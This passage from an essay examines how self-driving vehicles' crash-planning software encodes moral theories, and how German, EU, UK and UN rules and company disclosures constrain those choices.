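For *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, Poszler (2024) interviewed specialists in philosophy, artificial intelligence and cognitive science about building moral principles into software, and systematically reviewed the literature on the advantages and disadvantages of applying each ethical theory to self-driving vehicles. She then proposed a decision model for hazardous situations that starts with risk assessment, adjusts the calculation to how critical the situation is, and accounts for responsibility and the protection of vulnerable road users. The model comes with a list of value-laden terms that still need a technical definition. The list can't supply the weights, but regulators could use it to settle the meaning of each term publicly before an engineer has to choose a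 number.

### Whether a weighted sum can contain a duty

A deontologist can object that every term in the Munich formula measures risk or harm. The planner combines several views on how to distribute bad outcomes, but no term covers what the vehicle is permitted to do to someone. On the two-way street, braking scores worst on both the Bayes and equality terms and ties on maximin, so no positive weights on those terms can make the vehicle brake. The responsibility term can, with suitable weights, but because the pedestrian was at fault, not because the bystander has a right not to be involved.

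An engineer could try to add the right as another penalty, such as 1.5 times any risk that the vehicle shifts onto uninvolved people. With the Bayes and equality weights at 1, the totals become 0.304 for braking, 0.324 for crossing and 0.460 for the pavement, so the vehicle brakes. But if braking exposed the pedestrian to a risk of 0.45 instead of 0.40, its total would rise to 0.342 and the vehicle would steer at the oncoming driver. A larger penalty would only raise the pedestrian risk at which the vehicle makes this switch. A consequentialist would find the switch reasonable, because braking now risks more harm, but for a deontologist the oncoming driver's right can't depend on a difference of 0.05 in somebody else's risk.

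Unlike a weight, a constraint can protect the right, and the Munich planner could include one in its validity levels. The existing levels don't protect it. In the emergency, all three paths far exceed any plausible limit on acceptable risk, so the limit can't be used to choose between them. The level for predicted collisions might even count against the bystander. If the software predicted that braking would hit the pedestrian but that the path toward the bystander would probably avoid a collision, it would discard braking before comparing any costs.

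To keep the duty, a designer would have to add a level for paths that shift more than a negligible risk onto uninvolved people, and place it below the level for predicted collisions. Braking would then be the only option left on the two-way street, unless the pavement were empty. This design resembles the exceptional-driving principles of D'Amato and colleagues, with the weighted sum used to choose among the paths that the duties permit.

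Not every limit or ranking has this effect. Li and Okhrin's limit applies to the expected total over a whole drive, and to a weighted mixture of three terms, so their network could expose one person to a serious risk if the rest of the drive was safe enough. They also mention an earlier planner by Hong Wang and colleagues that ranks road users by priority and reduces collision risk in that order. This protects the top group from being outweighed, but because the planner ranks people, an uninvolved driver could still rank below a pedestrian who caused the danger.

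In ordinary traffic, most paths shift only a tiny risk onto anyone, so nearly all of them would satisfy the constraint. The weights would then determine how close the vehicle drives to a cyclist and how long it waits behind a scooter.

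## Which theories do laws and deployed vehicles follow?

In most countries, an authority has to approve a self-driving vehicle before it can carry passengers, so a company isn't free to choose any weights and constraints it likes. The approval rules allow some responses to the emergency on the two-way street and forbid others. They rarely name a moral theory, but we can usually work out which ones they rely on.

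### Germany's ethics rules

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed a commission of philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a bishop and car-industry executives, led by a former constitutional judge, Udo Di Fabio. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) produced 20 non-binding rules. Rule 2 would let the state license self-driving vehicles only if they cause less harm than human drivers. This is a utilitarian test, but the same rule places the protection of individuals above "all other utilitarian considerations".

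Rule 7 ranks human life above animals and property. The commission knew that this ranking could lead to bad results, because damage to property might mean an oil spill from a tanker or a power cut across a city region. It kept the rule because present technology can follow it and the results are good in most cases, which is the same reasoning a rule utilitarian would use.

For unavoidable accidents, Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, as well as offsetting victims against one another. Under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", and people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who do not.

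The ban on offsetting seems to conflict with the permission to reduce the number of injuries, since a vehicle that does so will sometimes injure one person instead of two. The commission answers that the vehicle is programmed before anyone knows who will be hurt, so a program that lowers the risk to every road user "in equal measure" is in the interests even of the people it later harms. It compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

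The commission had to reconcile this argument with a 2006 judgment in which Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down hijacked aircraft. In TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a commission member explains that a hijacked aircraft carries real people whom the authorities can identify, whereas a programmer doesn't choose any particular victim.

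That distinction is weaker than it looks, because the aviation law was also a general rule passed before anyone knew who would be on board, and it too might have lowered the average citizen's risk. If the court was right to consider the passengers at the moment of the attack, it seems equally reasonable to consider the bystander at the moment of the swerve, when the vehicle's cameras have already detected her.

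"In equal measure" is also hard to satisfy. In an invented example, a program lowers the yearly risk of death from 20 to 10 per million for people who mostly walk, and from 30 to 29 per million for people who mostly drive. Everyone gains, but not equally, so the program fails on a strict reading. On a looser reading, any program that leaves nobody worse off would be acceptable. A policy of driving onto an occupied pavement fails on either reading, because it raises the risk to people who never step out in front of traffic.

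The last part of rule 9 directly rules out steering onto the pavement. It may not protect the oncoming driver, who helps to create the risks of traffic, but the ban on offsetting victims probably does, so braking is the remaining option. The commission could not agree on cases where several people are already in immediate danger. It thought it reasonable to demand the action that kills the fewest people, but asked for further study. It also refused to require passengers to sacrifice themselves, and did not treat their self-protection as automatically less important than protecting other innocent people.

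Rule 8 explains why the commission left so much undecided. Under German law, a human driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully, but a court may decide afterwards that he was not to blame. The commission thought programmers could not turn such a judgement into a rule in advance. Without such a rule, however, the vehicle's general control software determines the outcome.

### What became law

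Germany's 2021 Autonomous Driving Act added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. According to the Library of Congress (2021), the section requires a vehicle's accident-avoidance system to avoid and reduce damage and to give the highest priority to human life. If the system cannot avoid endangering someone's life, it must not give further weight to personal characteristics.

Parliament left the rest of rule 9 out of Section 1e, which neither bans offsetting victims nor gives uninvolved people special protection. A planner that counts every death equally and mounts the pavement to reduce the total could satisfy the section's wording, as could one that always brakes. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, therefore refers to the Act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas.

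The Act is much stricter about everyday traffic rules. If a vehicle could continue only by breaking the law, it must bring itself to a safe stop. It would therefore stop for a fallen branch if driving around it meant crossing a solid centre line. The Act leaves the exception to a human technical supervisor, who can then approve a manoeuvre around the branch. This works when there is time to wait for approval, but not when a pedestrian has just stepped out.

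### The European Union's approval rules

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the technical conditions for approving fully automated vehicles, requires a vehicle to brake or steer to avoid foreseeable collisions and to minimise risks to its occupants and other road users. If danger to human life is unavoidable, the software may not weight people by personal characteristics or prioritise protecting the occupants over protecting people outside the vehicle.

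The ban on subordinating outsiders settles a question that section 1e leaves open, because it forbids any setting of the ethical knob that counts the passenger's life for more than a stranger's. The passenger's life could still count for less. An inspector who saw only that a vehicle braked on the two-way street could not tell whether it had complied. It would break the rule if it braked because its passenger counts 20 times as much as anyone else, but not if it braked because of a duty not to redirect danger.

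The ban also stops manufacturers from selling protective vehicles to win over reluctant buyers, a strategy Nyholm thinks a utilitarian might recommend if it reduced deaths overall.

The ban on weighting people by personal characteristics is hard to apply because age can affect how likely a person is to die in a crash. Suppose that the same impact would kill an 80-year-old with a probability of 0.3 and a 20-year-old with a probability of 0.1. A planner that uses age to predict injuries will hit the younger person if it must hit one of them, even though it values both lives equally. A planner that ignores age will underestimate the danger to the older person. The regulation doesn't define "personal characteristics", so it is unclear whether using age to predict injuries counts as weighting. The question didn't arise for the Munich planner because its harm model left out age.

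Under a further provision, the vehicle should take account of how vulnerable the road users involved are. Giving a cyclist more protection than someone in a car clearly fits this. Wheelchair users are a less clear case. The regulation lists them among the road users to detect, but using a wheelchair could count as either a way of travelling or a personal characteristic. The same doubt applies to helmets. Avoiding a rider because they have no helmet takes account of vulnerability and doesn't rely on anything as personal as age, so the regulation might well permit it, even though it puts careful riders at a disadvantage.

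The table compares the three texts on the questions that divide the theories.

| Question | German ethics rules | Section 1e | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | No weighting | No weighting | No weighting |
| Numbers of people | No offsetting, but general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | Open | Open |
| Passengers against others | No duty of self-sacrifice | Open | People outside may not rank lower |
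| Uninvolved people | Those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice them | Open | Open |

All three reject weighing people by age, which rules out both the strong preference for sparing the young found in the Moral Machine and a utilitarian count of life years based on each person's age. On the number of people at risk, the EU regulation's instruction to minimise risks could mean minimising the total risk or the risk to any one person. On the two-way street, the vehicle would steer onto the pavement under the first reading and into the oncoming lane under the second.

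Officials have not yet filled these gaps. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, advise manufacturers and approval authorities in detail on testing and safety targets, but not on the section about emergencies. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended Regulation 2022/1426 without changing that section. It removed the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year only for automated valet parking.

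### Sharing risk between groups

The EU regulation also requires a vehicle to be free of unreasonable risk overall. As Ciuffo and colleagues explain, each manufacturer sets its own criteria and has to justify them. The regulation offers one possible figure, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death every 10 million hours. At that rate, a million vehicles driving for an hour a day would kill about 37 people a year. The figure does not distinguish between deaths of passengers and deaths of cyclists.

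In its 2020 report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, an expert group set up by the European Commission recommended that no category of road user should face more risk from self-driving vehicles than from the same amount of human driving. It also suggested that vehicles could behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to make up for their greater vulnerability.

Suppose human driving kills 500 people in vehicles and 300 pedestrians and cyclists each year (these numbers are invented). One type of self-driving fleet would cut deaths in vehicles to 100 but raise deaths among pedestrians and cyclists to 310. Another would cut them to 200 and 250. A utilitarian would choose the first fleet because it would cause 410 deaths a year rather than 450. The expert group's condition rules out that fleet because pedestrians and cyclists would be worse off than they are with human drivers.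 The condition is close to a theory of justice that takes human driving as its starting point, and in this example following it would lead to 40 more deaths a year than the utilitarian choice.

The group considered a vehicle's behaviour in an unavoidable crash ethical if it results from how the vehicle continuously distributes risk to improve safety and equality between categories of road users. It did not write a rule about whom to hit. Geisslinger and his colleagues built their planner to match this approach. However, the approach protects categories rather than individuals, and on the two-way street the careless pedestrian and the bystander belong to the same category. Their combined risk is lower if the vehicle mounts the pavement than if it brakes, so protecting pedestrians as a group would favour mounting the pavement, which endangers the bystander.

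### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 bases its safety standard on a kind of driver instead of a list of prohibitions. It requires the government to publish safety principles designed to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. The Department for Transport collected evidence on the principles in 2025, as part of a plan to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

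The United Nations rules use almost the same standard. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a vehicle must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that a manufacturer shows this with a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, rather than by passing one numerical test.

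In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two instruments under separate treaties, a global technical regulation and UN Regulation No. 185. Countries that voted for the technical regulation have to begin considering it for their own law. Regulation No. 185 can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because the United Nations (2026) sent it to its treaty's members as a draft on 30 July and they have six months to respond. It becomes binding unless more than one-fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the new rules would enter into force in about a month, which can't be right for Regulation No. 185. Officials were also still drafting guidance on how to interpret both texts, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists it for discussion in September.

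A standard based on a good driver has much in common with virtue ethics, a tradition that goes back to Aristotle. In a common version, the right act is what a person with virtues such as honesty, courage and good judgement would do in the circumstances. Such a person learns through experience to notice what matters in a situation and give it the right weight, without working from a complete list of rules.

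The British standard works well in court. British law already defines careless driving as driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver, and magistrates know roughly what such a driver does. The standard also covers cases that rule-writers did not foresee. For example, a careful driver slows down beside a parked ice-cream van because a child may run out from behind it.

A programmer doesn't have the same help, because the standard describes a model driver without giving a procedure for driving like one. Someone has to turn "careful" into a speed past the van and a distance from the cyclist. Nyholm finds it hard to derive any instructions for crashes from virtue ethics. On the two-way street, the standard is most useful a few seconds before the emergency, when a careful driver might have seen the pedestrian near the kerb and slowed down. Once she steps out, careful and competent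 drivers may do different things, and a court would probably excuse most of them.

The model also includes human limits. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes one second to react travels about 14 metres before braking. Over the same distance, a vehicle that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² would have slowed to about 14 km/h. A vehicle that only matched a careful human could therefore hit people it was able to avoid. The British Act sets the human level as a minimum, but does not specify how far a vehicle must exceed it when its equipment allows.

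Engineers have made part of the standard precise. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, built a computer model of a driver who is sober and always watching the road. In a 2022 Waymo study, this model avoided 62.5% of a set of simulated fatal crashes, and Waymo's software avoided 75%. The comparison measures attention and reaction time, which are part of competence. It is much less informative about care, such as how much delay a good driver would accept to give a cyclist more room.

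A fleet can also meet the standard on average and still do something no careful person would do. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her. Its software misclassified the collision as an impact on the vehicle's side, so the taxi began to pull over and dragged her about six metres. A human driver would have known that someone might be under the car. The EU regulation creates a similar danger if engineers apply it literally, because it requires a vehicle that has been in an accident to aim first to stop and then to move to a safe position.

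Virtue ethics may have more to offer the people involved with the vehicle. Nyholm discusses Mark Coeckelbergh's argument that a car's design affects how careful and responsible its users feel. John Danaher is more pessimistic and thinks handing tasks to machines may give people less practice at acting morally. When a vehicle does all the driving, its passengers have little to be careful about, so the virtues that matter most are those of the people who design it, supervise it and decide when it is ready.

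### What companies disclose

The best-known company statement came from Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes, who told an interviewer at the 2016 Paris motor show that the firm's self-driving cars would always give priority to the people inside. He reportedly argued that a car should save the person it can be sure of saving. After an outcry, von Hugo said that his remarks had been taken out of context and that Mercedes had made no such decision. Nyholm suggests that some of the critics may not have expected to own a Mercedes, which would fit the survey finding that people want other people's cars to minimise harm.

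Part of von Hugo's argument was that the outcome is usually more certain for a vehicle's own passenger than for a stranger, who may jump out of the way. A calculation of expected harm already accounts for this difference through its probabilities, so the difference doesn't justify giving the passenger extra weight. The EU regulation now forbids approving a vehicle with the policy he described.

American regulators have been less demanding. In 2016 the federal road safety agency asked manufacturers to explain how their vehicles would resolve ethical conflicts, but it dropped the request from its guidance the following year. Since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes. These reports show who was hurt, but not which other paths the planning software evaluated or how it compared them.

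In its published safety case, Waymo aims for an absence of unreasonable risk across its service. It keeps the weights inside its planner private, as is normal in the industry, but outsiders can see how injuries are distributed. Waymo researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. If the figures are right, both groups are better off than with human drivers, as the EU expert group recommended.

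These figures don't show that Waymo gives pedestrians and passengers equal weight. As with Geisslinger's selfish planner, a fleet that avoided crashes only to protect its passengers could still have excellent figures for pedestrians. If a neural network chooses the path, the company may not know how much weight the network has learned to give pedestrians' safety relative to passengers'.

A regulator with access to a vehicle's software and a good simulator could find out which theory the vehicle follows. It could raise the risk to a cyclist step by step, keep the rest of the scene fixed, and record the point at which the vehicle slows down or exposes its passenger to more danger. The UN rules already require manufacturers to show that their virtual testing tools are credible, so many of the tools for this test should exist.

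### How often vehicles face a choice of victim

Engineers often argue that such choices almost never occur. Andrew Chatham, an engineer on the Google project that became Waymo, told the *Guardian* in 2016 that his team had yet to encounter one. He said the answer would almost always be to brake hard, and that if a car did face such a choice, its software would have made a mistake some seconds earlier. Nyholm agrees that braking is often best, but gives slippery roads and heavy traffic close behind as exceptions. He thinks it is irresponsible to plan only for the easy cases.

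The best indirect evidence comes from reconstructed crashes. In 2021 Waymo published simulations of fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it. When the software replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the rest, another vehicle hit the Waymo vehicle from behind. This suggests that most fatal crashes could be avoided without hitting anybody else. But Waymo tested its own software, and crashes caused by human drivers may not resemble those that self-driving vehicles will cause.

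Crash records don't directly show how many crashes involved a real choice between victims. A police report describes the person who was hit and usually doesn't mention anyone who would have been hit if the driver had swerved. If one fatal crash in 100 involved such a choice, the fleet of a million vehicles with about 37 deaths a year would have such a crash roughly once every three years. The true share could be much higher or lower.

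Self-driving vehicles could provide the missing evidence, because their planners compare many paths before choosing one. The EU regulation requires them to record when an emergency manoeuvre starts and ends, with the time, the place and, where appropriate, the reason. It does not require them to record the rejected paths or the estimated risk on each. The German commission wanted an independent public agency to study accidents involving automated vehicles and pass on the lessons. If vehicles also recorded the rejected paths, such an agency could count how often a vehicle had a choice of victim and check what it chose.
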